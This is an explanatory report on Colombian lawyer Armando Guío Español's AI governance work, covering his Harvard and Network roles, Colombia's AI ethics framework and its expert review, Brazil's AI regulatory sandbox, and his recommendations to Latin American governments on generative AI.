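# Armando Guío Español's work on AI governance at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers

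## Guío's roles at Harvard and the questions he brought there

Armando Guío Español is a Colombian lawyer who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence and other new technologies. He has advised several Latin American governments, and since 2018 he has held posts at or close to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. He also became executive director of the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers, which connects more than 100 academic centers around the world. Much of his work concerns how developing countries, especially those in Latin America, should regulate digital technology.

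The Berkman Klein Center studies the internet, digital technology and their effects on society. It began at Harvard's law school, and Harvard made it a university-wide body in 2008 (Culture Digitally, 2018). Part of its stated mission is "to assess the need or lack thereof for laws and sanctions" in cyberspace. Each year it takes in an international group of fellows, who come for a set term with a research project, while affiliates have a looser, continuing tie. According to the Center's *About Us*, more than 500 people from over 40 countries have belonged to this community. The Center describes it as one of "independent thinkers", so a fellow's opinions are not the Center's.

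A group of academic centers launched the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers (the Network, or NoC) at a Harvard symposium in 2012. According to the Network's *Roadmap 2017-18* (2017), they felt that internationally coordinated research on the internet was lacking. Members set their own research agendas and cooperate through joint studies, conferences and exchanges of researchers, while a small Secretariat handles the daily work. According to the Nexa Center, a founding member in Turin, the Network grew from eight founders to 76 centers by November 2016. Culture Digitally counted closer to sixty, with more than half in Europe and only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

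### From student to executive director

Guío earned his law degree from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá in 2014. He studied for a Master of Laws at Harvard from 2015 to 2016, then gave legal advice on privacy. He told Tanvi Kanchinadam in *Get to Know Berkman Klein Fellow Armando Guio-Espanol* that artificial intelligence and robotics were starting to raise new problems for privacy law, and that he wanted to understand the policy side of them. So he went to Oxford for a Master of Public Policy, which he completed in 2018. The Berkman Klein Center then made him a fellow for 2018–19 with Youth and Media, its team on young people and digital technology.

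By December 2020 he was an affiliate, the title used in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020), though it is unclear when his title changed. In an older, undated profile, the Center also called him an "active collaborator" of the Network who was helping to carry out its plans for the coming years.

He had become the Network's executive director by November 2024. By then, the Datasphere Initiative, an organization that works on data governance, had quoted him under that title in an undated online notice, and his profile at Rice University's Baker Institute, *Armando Guio Español*, was also online. He is a nonresident scholar at the institute, which works on policy. Neither source gives a starting year, nor do the Center's own profiles. The likeliest guess is 2023 or 2024, because the Center's profile of him as an "active collaborator" also lists an article of his from May 2023. This is a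 loose guess, since biographical notes go out of date. *Armando Guio-Espanol*, a profile from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, gives his title as executive director in the heading but still calls him an "active collaborator" in the body.

His position in late 2026 is almost as unclear. On March 4, 2026, he wrote to the network's members on behalf of the Secretariat to welcome five new centers from Indonesia, Japan, South Africa and the United States. That message, in the Nexa Center's *Welcoming New Centers to the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers!* (2026), is the last dated evidence that he held the role. The OECD still listed him as executive director that November, but in the same partly updated profile. He probably still held the post at the end of the year.

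### Advising governments

While he held these posts, Guío also worked for governments under other employers. In its 2020 interview, the Center described him as both its affiliate and a consultant for CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. He drafted the "Ethical Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Colombia" for the Colombian government, which published this set of principles in draft in 2020. According to the Center's older profile, he also led the design of the region's first governmental council on AI while consulting for CAF.

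The OECD credits him with designing Colombia's first AI strategy and advising Brazilian authorities on their first proposal for a regulatory sandbox for generative AI (a sandbox lets firms test products under supervision while a regulator relaxes or adapts some rules). The Center's older note describes him more modestly as "actively involved" in the strategies of several countries. People usually supply their own biographical notes, and none of these names anyone who worked with him, so they are better evidence of which jobs he held than of how much he contributed to the results.

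Some of this work seems to predate the fellowship. In September 2025, the Berkman Klein Center's *Against the Odds* (2025) introduced an essay he had written for the Harvard magazine *ReVista* and quoted him on "eight years immersed in regional AI policymaking". Eight years earlier was 2017, a year before he became a fellow. The essay describes his time working with the Colombian president, another job outside Harvard.

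Guío's advice to a ministry also does not commit the Network. Under the *Guiding Principles* of the Network of Interdisciplinary Internet & Society Research Centers, it operates independently of governments and takes no formal positions on policy. He also sits on expert groups of the OECD, UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, but these appointments are separate from both roles.

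Guío's work for the Center overlapped with his work for the Colombian government. An undated profile from Sterlington, the law firm where he was an associate, says he had been a "project lead" between the Center and the government on AI policy, a liaison role that the Center's own profiles of him do not mention. In November 2020, the Center and the government brought experts together to discuss the Ethical Framework, which Guío had drafted for the government while affiliated with the Center.

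### Do age limits protect young people or shut them out?

Kanchinadam's interview, part of a series that the Center's 2018 summer interns made about the incoming fellows, doesn't cover this consulting. In it, Guío connected his research plans to youth unemployment in Latin America. He said Colombia had 600,000 people who neither studied nor worked and were easily drawn into illegal groups. Technology might help such young people find work, but he suspected that rules meant to keep them safe online were also keeping them offline. He wanted to spend the fellowship finding out which effect was larger.

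Guío argued that young people who cannot use digital services do not learn the digital skills a modern economy requires, and that this loss falls on historically marginalized groups. In his view, a government could therefore end up running "a social control policy" without intending to, because everyone involved sincerely believes they are protecting children. He feared that the loss of skills across a whole generation would make it impossible for developing countries to catch up with rich ones. He did not claim to know that this was happening. "Perhaps we are protecting them! And that's something we want!" he told Kanchinadam. But he objected that policymakers were acting on alarming news stories without having checked.

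His example was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had begun to apply in May 2018. Article 8 sets the age at which children can consent on their own when an online service relies on consent to process personal data. The default is 16, and each member country may lower it to as little as 13. Below the limit, a parent has to give or authorize the consent. Guío described this more loosely as a minimum age for using Facebook or WhatsApp, although the law requires a parent's permission rather than banning younger users. Even so, children whose parents are absent or wary may be shut out, and a company may find it cheaper to turn younger users away than to check who has permission.

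Europe's lawmakers had recommended 16, and individual countries had chosen 13, 14 or 15. "Every single country is saying something completely different," Guío said, and he concluded from this that there was no evidence for any of the numbers.

The different ages do not show that the evidence was missing. Two governments can read the same studies and choose different ages because one cares more about children's privacy and the other more about early access. Their schools may differ, and so may the help that parents can give. If the risks of being online fall gradually between the ages of 12 and 17, no study will identify one birthday as the right threshold, just as no study does for voting. Since the regulation left the choice to each country, some variation was likely however good the research was. Agreement would also have proved little, as legislatures often copy each other's numbers. The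 variation does suggest that no finding was strong enough to settle the matter for everyone. To show that the evidence was missing altogether, someone would have to check each country's legislative record for what lawmakers relied on, and Guío did not mention any such search.

The differing age limits could themselves help produce the evidence he was asking for. A 14-year-old can consent alone in a country where the limit is 13, but not in a neighboring country where it is 16. Researchers could compare how the two groups' digital skills and exposure to online harm changed after 2018. Children who lie about their age would make the comparison less accurate, but it would still come closer to an answer than the list of age limits does.

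His case for studying the question in Latin America is stronger, and it does not depend on the European inference. He noted that the existing studies came largely from the United States and Europe. A teenager with a computer at home and another at school loses little by waiting two years for a social media account. A teenager who can get online only through a phone and a messaging app could lose much more from the same wait, and research on teenagers with better access cannot measure how much.

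Kanchinadam argued that technology is already present in the lives of marginalized people, often as a means of tracking them and restricting what they can get, so more contact with it is not obviously a gain. In reply, Guío returned to the subject of access. Yet later in the conversation he called the profiling of people by governments and financial institutions "quite dangerous" and wanted limits on it, and he warned about biases built into algorithms. A rule that keeps a 14-year-old's data out of a company's files is one such limit. Guío never fully reconciled wider access with these limits, but he came closest when he argued that citizens should learn to collect and use data themselves, rather than only supply it as they do now.

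### Regulation, privacy and who gains from data

Guío favored regulation, and his argument about age limits was not a plea for less of it. He dismissed as "romantic" the notion that innovation had flourished because nobody was regulating it, and thought many countries innovated because they had proper regulation that allowed for it. He said that companies are right to seek profit but also do unintended harm, which regulation should correct. He thought companies wanted good rules, since without any "things will be disastrous for them". He named no country or industry in support, so this remains an opinion. It fits his later specialty, the regulatory sandbox, which rests on the idea that a regulator can help a new product develop.

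Kanchinadam observed that many South Asian languages have no word for privacy and asked Guío how he dealt with such differences. Guío drew on Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, who disputes the claim that rights are a Western invention. Guío argued that people everywhere have an interest in seeing information about themselves protected and, to some degree, under control. But Europeans, North Americans and Latin Americans have different histories, and no region should expect the others to share its particular worries. On this view, a European age limit has no special authority in Colombia, even if Colombians value privacy as much as Europeans do. Guío hoped for an eventual international agreement on privacy and digital rights, but thought the discussion had to begin within each country before moving to the international level.

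He also complained that websites based in the United States and Europe collect data from people in the Global South, and said "we're not gaining anything from that". He meant public benefits, since users do get the services in return. He asked whether anyone used the data to improve policy, regulation or living conditions in the countries it came from, or whether it served as one more instrument of control. He noted that trade negotiators had begun to discuss the same question. He gave no figures in the interview and did not propose how a country might claim its share.

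### A hub for Latin America

Guío hoped the fellowship would give policymakers usable data sets and other information on how people in developing countries use technology. The Center's profiles of him list no data set or study from that year. In the interview, he also proposed that Latin America have its own version of the Digital Asia Hub, which Kanchinadam found among the most fascinating parts of the conversation.

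The Digital Asia Hub is an internet policy think tank that the Center had incubated and that had recently become independent. Guío was impressed that it arranged events where Asian policymakers could meet academics, companies and others concerned with regulating new technology. He wanted a Latin American group that would do similar work, tell policymakers which discussions mattered, and get people to collaborate across borders. He said Latin American countries shared the same concerns about access to information, privacy and freedom on the internet, but he saw the amount of division and nationalism among them as a political obstacle.

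Guío had good reason to expect that the idea would be welcome. In its *Roadmap 2017-18*, the Network had already called itself "the perfect platform" for creating such groups in other regions, and a European hub was in preparation. The Network had also held a conference on Latin American internet policy in Buenos Aires in 2015, and the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro was coordinating the Network when Guío gave his interview.

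## The expert review of Colombia's draft AI ethics framework

In 2020, Guío wrote the principle on children and adolescents, one of ten in the Colombian government's draft Ethical Framework. The Berkman Klein Center then invited experts to comment on how the draft treated young people.

The work started from the National Policy for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence, which Colombia's government adopted in November 2019. The policy is usually called CONPES 3975, after the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), which approves such documents. In it, the government listed principles that an ethical framework should take into account and asked the framework's future drafters to learn from other countries.

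### The August 2020 draft

CAF commissioned the draft for the office in the Colombian presidency that handled economic affairs and digital transformation. Guío Español (2020) offered it in *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* as a starting point for a national conversation and noted that it did not represent the official views of the government or CAF. Víctor Manuel Muñoz, one of the draft's three reviewers, later wrote a paper about the framework with Guío Español.

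Guío argued that a country should agree on ethics before it regulates. He thought principles disrupt innovation less than laws do and give a government time to collect evidence that might later justify binding rules. He limited the draft to the kinds of AI in use at the time and considered debates about conscious machines a distraction from systems that already affected thousands of people.

He also advised the government to choose from the many existing AI principles and work out what each would mean in Colombia. To survey them, he used a study that the Center had published in January 2020, which mapped the principles proposed by governments, companies, civil society groups and others. He took examples of AI's effects on human rights from another of the Center's studies. The draft therefore already drew on the Center's research months before the roundtable, and this is the clearest evidence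 of the Center's influence on the framework.

The draft proposed ten principles:

| Principle | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Full information on a system's design, operation and impact, without exposing confidential business information |
| Explanation | Information that users and affected people can understand |
| Privacy | No use of personal information, and no profiling, without people's authorization |
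| Human control | Full human control over decisions at first, with more autonomy for systems as the technology matures in Colombia |
| Safety | No harm to people's physical or mental health |
| Responsibility | Shared liability for designers, developers and users of a system, unless the fault clearly lies with one of them |
| Non-discrimination | No results that harm a particular group or limit the rights of historically marginalized people |
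| Inclusion | A part for marginalized groups in designing, building, using and evaluating systems |
| Rights of children and adolescents | Priority for their rights and best interests |
| Social benefit | A clear and identifiable benefit to society |

Guío applied each principle to data, algorithms and professional practices, a division he took from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo. He suggested tools for carrying out the principles, including audits of algorithms, risk management and internal codes of ethics. Organizations could choose the tools that suited them, and he admitted that none guaranteed success. But he wanted two accuracy checks to be compulsory before anyone deployed a system. One was a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of correct and incorrect prediction. The other was the F1 score, which falls if a system raises many false alarms or misses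 many real cases.

### The principle on children and adolescents

Under the ninth principle, nobody could justify an AI system that harmed the best interests of children or adolescents. The draft also called for education to help them understand the technology. The rest of the principle followed the same three-part division:

- **Data:** nobody may use young people's data except in activities related to their best interests.
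- **Algorithms:** young people should be able to understand a system's design, especially if it affects their development or well-being. Designers should avoid any algorithm that harms minors, particularly through bullying or discrimination.
- **Practices:** developers should take young people into account when a system concerns their activities, and should give them specific ways to participate and to judge its effects on them. Training programs should teach them how AI works, with an emphasis on ethics.

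The rule on data is in some tension with Guío's suspicion in 2018 that protective rules were keeping young people offline. The provisions on education and participation are closer to his earlier concerns because they treat young people as future users and critics of the technology.

The Berkman Klein Center wrote in *BKC Policy Practice on AI Hosts Expert Review* (December 2020) that Guío's work with the Center and its Youth and Media team "directly shaped" the framework's vision, especially its focus on youth. Guío told the Center that he could not have done the project "without being part of the BKC community". He explained that when he arrived in 2018, countries such as Colombia did not see AI as a priority and many myths surrounded it, and that his time at the Center taught him what the technology could really do. In that comment he credits the Center with his understanding of AI in general,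 so the more specific claim about youth is the Center's own.

The claim is plausible, but Colombian law probably explains some of the principle too. Under Article 44 of the 1991 constitution, children's rights prevail over the rights of others, and Guío titled his principle "Prevalence of the rights of children and adolescents". Colombia's 2012 data protection law already barred most processing of minors' personal data, so Guío could have written the rule on data without the Center's influence. The Center more likely influenced the parts about understandable algorithms and participation, which go further than those two legal rules.

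### The roundtable and the public consultation

The Center held the roundtable with the Colombian government on November 24, 2020, through Policy Practice: AI, its program for helping governments and organizations put AI principles into practice. More than 25 people from around the world took part. Ryan Budish, an assistant research director at the Center, facilitated the event. Guío opened with a presentation on Colombia's goals for the framework and how the country was creating it. Sandra Cortesi, the director of Youth and Media, then moderated the discussion, which began with short, provocative statements from a few participants on subjects such as young people's privacy and their role in designing technology.

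Guío therefore presented his own draft to an institution he belonged to, in a discussion led by the head of his former team. The review was not independent, although people who knew his work may have given better advice than strangers would have. Nearly everything known about the review comes from the host.

Urs Gasser, the Center's executive director, spoke with President Iván Duque at a separate public event, where Duque launched the draft. They discussed the role of governments in shaping AI policy and the trade-offs in an ethical framework. Gasser stressed that "how we arrive at these value judgments" matters as well as the decisions themselves. The Center's account doesn't connect any change in the draft to this exchange.

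Sources disagree about when the public could comment. LATINNO's *Ethical Framework for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of citizen participation in Latin America, dates the consultation from the beginning of 2020 to August. Citizens could read the text on a government website and email their comments. But the discussion draft is dated August 2020, and in December the Berkman Klein Center described the roundtable as part of a larger consultation that Duque had "recently launched". The Center's account is more reliable because it was written within weeks of the events. Most likely the main consultation was in the second half of 2020 and was still open in late November. LATINNO may have recorded an earlier round, or confused the start with the end.

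### The feedback and the final text

After the roundtable, the Policy Practice team wrote up the comments and sent them to Guío. The Berkman Klein Center's *Summary Report of Expert Roundtable on Colombia's Draft AI Ethical Framework* groups the comments into four areas. Participants wanted the youth principle to be "dynamic and reflective of unique contexts" and to balance protection, provision and empowerment. They also wanted it to provide for dialogue among different groups about how to carry it out, and they wanted legal and policy frameworks to support it.

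Each of these points concerns a real weakness in the August draft. The draft applied the same rule to a six-year-old and a 17-year-old, although their needs and abilities differ greatly. It set strict limits on the use of young people's data but was vaguer about how they should benefit from AI. It promised them ways to participate but did not name anyone to organize them, and it did not bind companies or ministries to follow the principle.

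It is much harder to establish whether the advice changed the framework. The Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025) dates the framework's publication to March 2021. By then it had four authors, Guío, Tamayo, Gómez and Mujica, according to a 2023 citation by Bogotá's health department, the Secretaría Distrital de Salud. *The Colombian case*, a 2021 paper by Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, lists nine principles instead of ten. Transparency and explanation had become one principle, and the rights of children remained a separate one.

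The roundtable probably did not lead to the merger. For their list of nine principles, Muñoz and his co-authors cite a 2020 version of the framework that they had consulted by December 10, only 16 days after the event. The merger also has no particular connection with young people. The children's principle was already in the August draft, so its survival cannot be credited to the roundtable either. A change within the principle, such as different rules for younger and older children or a named body to organize participation, would be evidence of influence. The published accounts of the review do not identify any such change, so the review's effect on the final wording remains unproven.

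Muñoz and colleagues claim that the government held a series of discussions with international organizations, NGOs, companies, students and university leaders, and incorporated the conclusions of each into the text. University representatives, for example, stressed the need to teach ethics in AI courses. The paper does not mention the Harvard roundtable. Muñoz and colleagues had also taken part in the process they describe: Guío wrote the draft, Muñoz reviewed it and Tamayo was an author of the final version.

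Outside researchers were more critical. In *Inteligencia Artificial y participación en América Latina*, a study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022) examined how Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay made their AI strategies, with the Ethical Framework as the Colombian case. They drew on official documents and answers from local informants who had taken part. Across the four countries, they found that governments relied on basic methods such as collecting comments online or by email, and failed to include marginalized groups and people with disabilities effectively. They also found it hard to trace whether a government had accepted or rejected a comment, and why. A public table of comments and replies would have helped ordinary citizens in Colombia and shown what became of Harvard's advice.

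### Principles without penalties

The framework was a guide for public bodies, with no penalty for ignoring it. Flórez Rojas (2023), in *Pensamiento de diseño y marcos éticos para la Inteligencia Artificial*, compared how Colombia and Canada had involved different groups in their AI strategies. She objected that ethical principles do not enforce themselves and that breaking them has no tangible consequences. A Colombian law article, *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio* (2023), starts from the framework and argues for a mandatory one. In 2025, the Universidad Externado de Colombia still saw a need for institutions and compliance checks.

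Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organization, noted that Colombia placed high in several international indexes of AI policy, partly because it had the framework. But points awarded for publishing a document do not measure whether any ministry follows it. Karisma wanted governments to be more open about the aims and legal effects of such rules, and to show with evidence how they met the country's needs.

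Guío and his co-authors had already answered part of this criticism in their 2021 paper. They defended the framework as "soft law", meaning guidance without legal force, because it could adapt as the technology changed and would not scare organizations away from AI with the threat of sanctions. They relied on publicity instead of penalties. Colombia followed Amsterdam and Helsinki in creating a register where public bodies were to describe their AI projects, the ethical risks and the steps they were taking to reduce them. Each entry would also give a contact for citizens' questions and complaints. Guío and his co-authors expected agencies to compete for a good ethical reputation.

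The register could work for agencies that want to look responsible, but it is a weak check on an agency with something to hide, which has the most reason to submit a vague entry or none. The paper does not report how many agencies had filled in the register or name a project that changed because of it. One of its examples of socially beneficial AI is a system that Colombia's child welfare institute used when interviewing families who wanted to adopt. This system would be an especially good test of the principle on children, but the paper describes it without applying that principle.

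The authors also conceded that most ethical principles in Latin America, including some of Colombia's, lacked methods for putting them into practice. They cited research that found no evidence that a code of ethics affects software developers' decisions. As one remedy, they proposed that companies test the framework in a controlled setting so that the government could adapt it for the private sector.

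In 2021, the government used Presidential Directive 03 to instruct national executive bodies to document their decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in projects that used AI, according to a summary by the Universidad de los Andes. The directive also emphasized ethical principles. It was closer to an obligation than the framework and similar in content, but the similarity alone does not show that one led to the other. A later team at the Presidencia de la República de Colombia wrote another ethics guide for public bodies, *Uso responsable de la IA*, which suggests that these bodies still needed guidance.

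### The expert mission and the 2025 policy

The Center continued its work with Colombia through an expert mission on AI, a group of specialists who advised the government on carrying out its policies. The government launched the mission on October 21, 2021, according to the Misión de Expertos en Inteligencia Artificial (2022), and Cortesi directed it. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Scholars Helped Guide Colombia's AI Policy Implementation* (2022) traces the mission to Policy Practice: AI and calls Guío, still a CAF consultant and Center affiliate, one of its "key" designers. Gasser and two other scholars from the Center, Malavika Jayaram and Lionel Brossi, were also members. CAF, the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank supported the mission.

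When the mission ended in July 2022, the Center listed the framework among its achievements and wrote that members had "participated in drafting" it. The mission itself cannot have helped draft it, because the framework came out seven months before the mission began. Some members had been involved earlier, as Cortesi was at the roundtable. But in 2020 the Center had described its contribution more modestly, as expert feedback, which fits the other evidence better.

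The learning site AprendeIA is a more tangible result. The mission launched it in Spanish and English to teach people in Colombia about AI, much as the youth principle had recommended for children and adolescents. Brossi praised it as the first open platform of its kind, but the Center's announcement included no figures on how many people used it or what they learned. The mission also started a policy lab on work and gender and helped prepare a plan for using AI to protect the environment. Guío predicted that the mission would "undoubtedly" shape public projects in Colombia and the rest of Latin America, but he was not a neutral judge because he was one of its designers.

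In February 2025, President Gustavo Petro's government approved CONPES 4144, a new national AI policy that built on CONPES 3975. The policy, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), kept ethics prominent by listing "Ethics and Governance" first among its six areas of action.

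## Recommendations to Latin American governments, and the replies

The Ethical Framework was advice to one government. Guío wrote about Latin America as a whole in three other texts, from 2021, 2023 and 2025, the first of which also covered developing countries in general. In 2021 he and his co-authors proposed a voluntary standard for AI, and in 2023 he wanted the region to start drafting legislation.

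### Why ordinary regulation might not suit developing countries

In the 2021 paper that defended the framework as soft law, Muñoz and colleagues also made a wider argument about regulation, starting from the harm that AI could do in poorer countries. Their first concern was disinformation. People who are new to the internet and use only a few apps have fewer ways to check a story, and many trust what they read. In 2019, 39% of Mexicans trusted social media, compared with a world average of 23%. They also expected AI to widen inequality, since only 47% of households in developing countries had internet access at home, compared with 87% in rich ones. Finally, they considered China's AI-driven "social credit" scoring a threat to privacy and free speech, and feared that governments would import it.

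They gave four technical reasons why such problems would be hard to address through traditional regulation. AI systems act with some autonomy, which makes it hard to establish who is liable when one causes damage. Outsiders cannot easily see how a system works, so lawmakers who write rules in advance may not know what they are regulating. Developers often work in several countries, outside the jurisdiction of any single legislature. The technology also changes faster than the law.

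They also argued that if a developing country copied a law such as the GDPR, small local firms would bear the cost. If it wrote strict rules of its own, they said, large technology companies might leave, because these companies earn only part of their revenue there.

They also found self-regulation unsatisfactory. Companies understand their own products and can change their rules quickly, but they also keep the information a government needs and gain little from holding back a profitable product. Most of them are based in rich countries and think first of the effects on people there.

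The technical reasons apply just as much to rich countries, and the European Union has legislated anyway. Only the economic reason is specific to developing countries, and the paper's own figures weaken part of it. Eight of the ten countries with the most Facebook users were in the developing world, and a company would be reluctant to give up its largest audiences. The threat to leave is more credible against a small country acting alone, which is a good reason for countries to act as a region.

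Their alternative was "smart regulation", a term from legal scholarship for flexible forms of control that involve companies and outside groups as well as the government. They wanted regulatory sandboxes, trials of draft rules, laws for particular sectors and a standard for AI. Their example of a sector law was a New York City bill that would require yearly bias audits of hiring software. The standard would set out steps for assessing a system's risks instead of listing permitted uses, and an independent body would certify products for their social and environmental effects. Other Latin American countries could adopt the standard and still write their own laws.

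The standard shares a weakness the authors had already found in self-regulation. A company that gains little from restraint also gains little from a certificate, unless its customers insist on one. The authors hoped consumers would look for the certificate, but gave no evidence that Latin American consumers do.

The paper's evidence for sandboxes was also thin in 2021. Colombia's financial regulator had opened one for financial technology, where firms could test products for two years under lighter rules. Its first project concerned moving money in and out of cryptocurrency exchanges, so the government could learn little about AI from it. A second sandbox was meant to help firms build privacy into AI projects from the start. The paper reports no results from either.

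### How a sandbox works: the Brazilian example

The term "sandbox" comes from software, where it means an isolated space for testing a program. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, began preparing one for AI through a partnership with CAF in May 2023, according to ANPD records. That October it asked the public to comment on the plan. The consultation document, *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (Guedes, Moraes and colleagues, 2023), lists Guío as one of four authors from CAF. This is firmer evidence of his role than the OECD's profile of him, although it does not show which parts he wrote.

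The ANPD scored and ranked the applicants and published the final list on October 14, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025* lists Metatext, Synapse and IA Greenworld as the three firms selected. A fourth firm, Prevvine, missed a place by a tenth of a point, but by the time testing began, Prevvine was taking part and IA Greenworld was not.

The regulator may then suspend certain requirements. Brazil's law on startups allows this during an experiment, so that a firm can try something without risking an immediate penalty. But Guedes and colleagues noted that a suspension is not always necessary, since a firm may mainly need advice on how the existing law applies to a new product. In its first report on the tests, the ANPD did not name any rule it had suspended for the three firms, so guidance may matter more than exemptions in this sandbox.

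Supervision takes up most of the work. A team at the University of São Paulo designed the procedure, which ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* divides into six cycles. The first is for preparation. Each of the other five has three phases:

1. Before the test, the firm describes its system, the data it uses, how mature the technology is, which other regulators are involved and how it will explain the system to users.
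2. During the test, the team tries out the system, sometimes by attacking it on purpose, and classifies its risks by likelihood and severity. It also checks which of the firm's promised safeguards are really in place.
3. Afterwards, the team gives the firm a written opinion, which guides the next cycle.

A firm leaves when the tests end or when a risk becomes serious enough to stop them. The ANPD procedure includes a plan for discontinuing a project, and the test results are meant to help decide whether to continue, restrict, adapt, expand or end the project. After the sixth cycle, the team is to suggest regulation based on what it has learned, but the ANPD or Congress would still have to act on the suggestions.

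So far, the sandbox has mostly shown how much preparation a test needs. According to ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, the first cycle began on March 18, 2026, and produced no test results, which were left for later reports. Connecting Prevvine's medical assistant, which is based on a language model, to the university's evaluation software took three rounds of adjustments. Five health professionals were then to try 30 prompts each. Synapse, which makes a system for managing crowds on railways, had to set up a secure connection before sharing data. Metatext, which sells security software for AI systems, narrowed its project to focus on transparency and on whether bank customers' data stays anonymous. The team also found that it needed a guide to making synthetic data for the tests.

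Almost three years passed between the partnership with CAF and the first cycle. This delay is a problem for the 2021 argument that the speed of AI was a reason to prefer experiments to legislation. A second pilot might start sooner, since a pilot is slow partly because everything in it is new. But if a regulator needs three years to begin testing language models, a different generation of models will be in use by then.

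A sandbox also reaches only the firms that apply. The three firms in Brazil's sandbox are local companies, not the large foreign developers that Guío and his co-authors thought developing countries would find hardest to regulate. The ANPD also has its own interest in the project, which Guedes and colleagues expected to strengthen the agency's claim to become Brazil's central AI regulator. Still, examining a medical chatbot's data flows and watching doctors question it should help a regulator write better rules for such products than only reading about them would.

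Policy prototyping tests a draft rule instead of a product. Companies choose one of their AI applications and act as if the rule already applied to it, while the rule's drafters look for duties that are unclear, expensive or useless. Nobody needs an exemption, because the rule is not yet in force. A prototype with Prevvine might involve carrying out the risk assessment that a pending bill would require, to see whether it uncovers anything a doctor would want to know.

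Muñoz and colleagues took their example from Open Loop, a program that had tested impact assessments for automated decisions with companies in Europe. One of its lessons was that a firm should assess both the risk that a system malfunctions and the risks of using it in a particular setting, which are harder to judge and require outside help. Muñoz and colleagues also wanted civil society groups to comment on prototypes. This condition is sensible because companies will notice a rule's costs to them before they notice that it fails to protect some people.

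### Six measures for generative AI

Guío wrote the second text, *Generative AI*, with Elisabeth Sylvan, also of the Berkman Klein Center, in May 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Unemployment in Latin America averaged 7%, and the OECD had estimated that automation might replace more than a quarter of the region's jobs. Guío and Sylvan argued that fear was understandable, but that governments should respond to the real risks. In their view, banning the technology would leave the region without influence over its design, while doing nothing would waste time and make economies less competitive. They addressed their six measures to governments due to meet in Santiago, Chile, that October.

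Two months later, Maia Levy Daniel, a technology policy specialist affiliated with the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, replied in *AI Regulation in Latin America Requires a Thoughtful Process* (2023). Levy Daniel agreed that responses should be proportionate but thought several of the recommendations were premature.

Sylvan and Guío's first recommendation was that governments continue their existing AI policies and involve the public more. They expected participants to find their governments more responsive and to learn about AI. They did not propose a way to involve the public, although the hard part in Colombia had been doing more than providing an email address for comments.

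Their second recommendation was to identify the public benefits of generative AI and explain them, for example shorter waits for government services. They thought the discussion in Latin America was mostly negative and focused on machines replacing people. Levy Daniel replied that this did not describe the public or private sector. Legislators in Costa Rica had presented an AI bill written by ChatGPT, and judges in Colombia, Bolivia, Mexico and Peru had used the chatbot in rulings and seemed eager to advertise it.

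Both descriptions could be accurate, because workers may fear a tool that officials like to show off. The essay's evidence of fear was about jobs, including a newspaper feature in which Colombians could check their own risk of being replaced. But its advice was for governments, and Levy Daniel's examples came from governments and courts. A judge who is proud of using ChatGPT needs a warning about invented case law more than a reminder of the benefits. Sylvan and Guío did ask governments to weigh benefits against risks, so the objection weakens their diagnosis more than their advice.

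The third measure was to set "societal guardrails" against problems such as plagiarism and falsehoods. Sylvan and Guio Español wanted governments to try different ways of applying ethical principles, and recommended the US government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as a reference for public bodies. For companies, they suggested ethical certificates and oversight at every stage of design and use. They said consumers should also demand ethical behavior.

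They added that AI tools "need to be vetted" but did not say by whom or against what criteria. Levy Daniel objected that respect for rights varies across the region and that such general advice can lend legitimacy to bad regulation. She wanted human rights impact assessments as a safeguard. Her objection is strong because the same power to approve chatbots could protect consumers in one country and let the government of another block any chatbot that criticizes it.

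The fourth measure was to speed up regulatory experiments and write a first draft of AI legislation for the region. Sandboxes and prototypes would come before extensive regulation and would test the draft. Sylvan and Guío suggested that the draft concentrate on human rights and on procedure rather than content. Guío had wanted the same emphasis on procedure in the 2021 standard, which was to be voluntary. The essay does not explain why he now wanted a draft law as well.

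Levy Daniel thought policymakers should not treat Latin America as a single unit. Countries differ in wealth, political power and the strength of their democracies, and in 2023 some were already writing AI laws while others had no strategy. The essay allows for some of these differences. Its first measure is for countries at any stage, and it warns against importing foreign laws that do not suit the region. But it refers to "the needs of the region" as if these were much the same everywhere.

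Later data support her. ECLAC's *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the United Nations' economic commission for the region produced with a Chilean research center, sorts countries by their progress in AI. Intelligent CIO LATAM reported that Chile, Brazil and Uruguay led with more than 60 points, while over a third of the countries had only limited capacities. A common law would place very different demands on Chile's regulators and on a country with no AI regulators. But common rules also prevent companies from choosing the country with the weakest ones, as Brookings, an American think tank, has pointed out. Shared minimum rules, with further duties for countries that can enforce them, would address much of the objection.

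The fifth measure was to teach AI skills, especially to women and children. Sylvan and Guio Español wanted people to understand how generative AI influences their choices as well as how to use it at work. They recommended adapting existing material, such as Colombia's AprendeIA and Finland's program to educate 1% of its population about AI. Women in Latin America had less access to technical training than men and held fewer technology jobs, so without special efforts they would have less say in how the region used AI. Levy Daniel did not dispute any of this.

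Finally, Sylvan and Guío urged governments to cooperate. If countries shared the results of their experiments and teaching programs, they could avoid repeating one another's mistakes, and shared data infrastructure would make the region more competitive. They proposed an "AI Alliance" of governments and other organizations with a common agenda.

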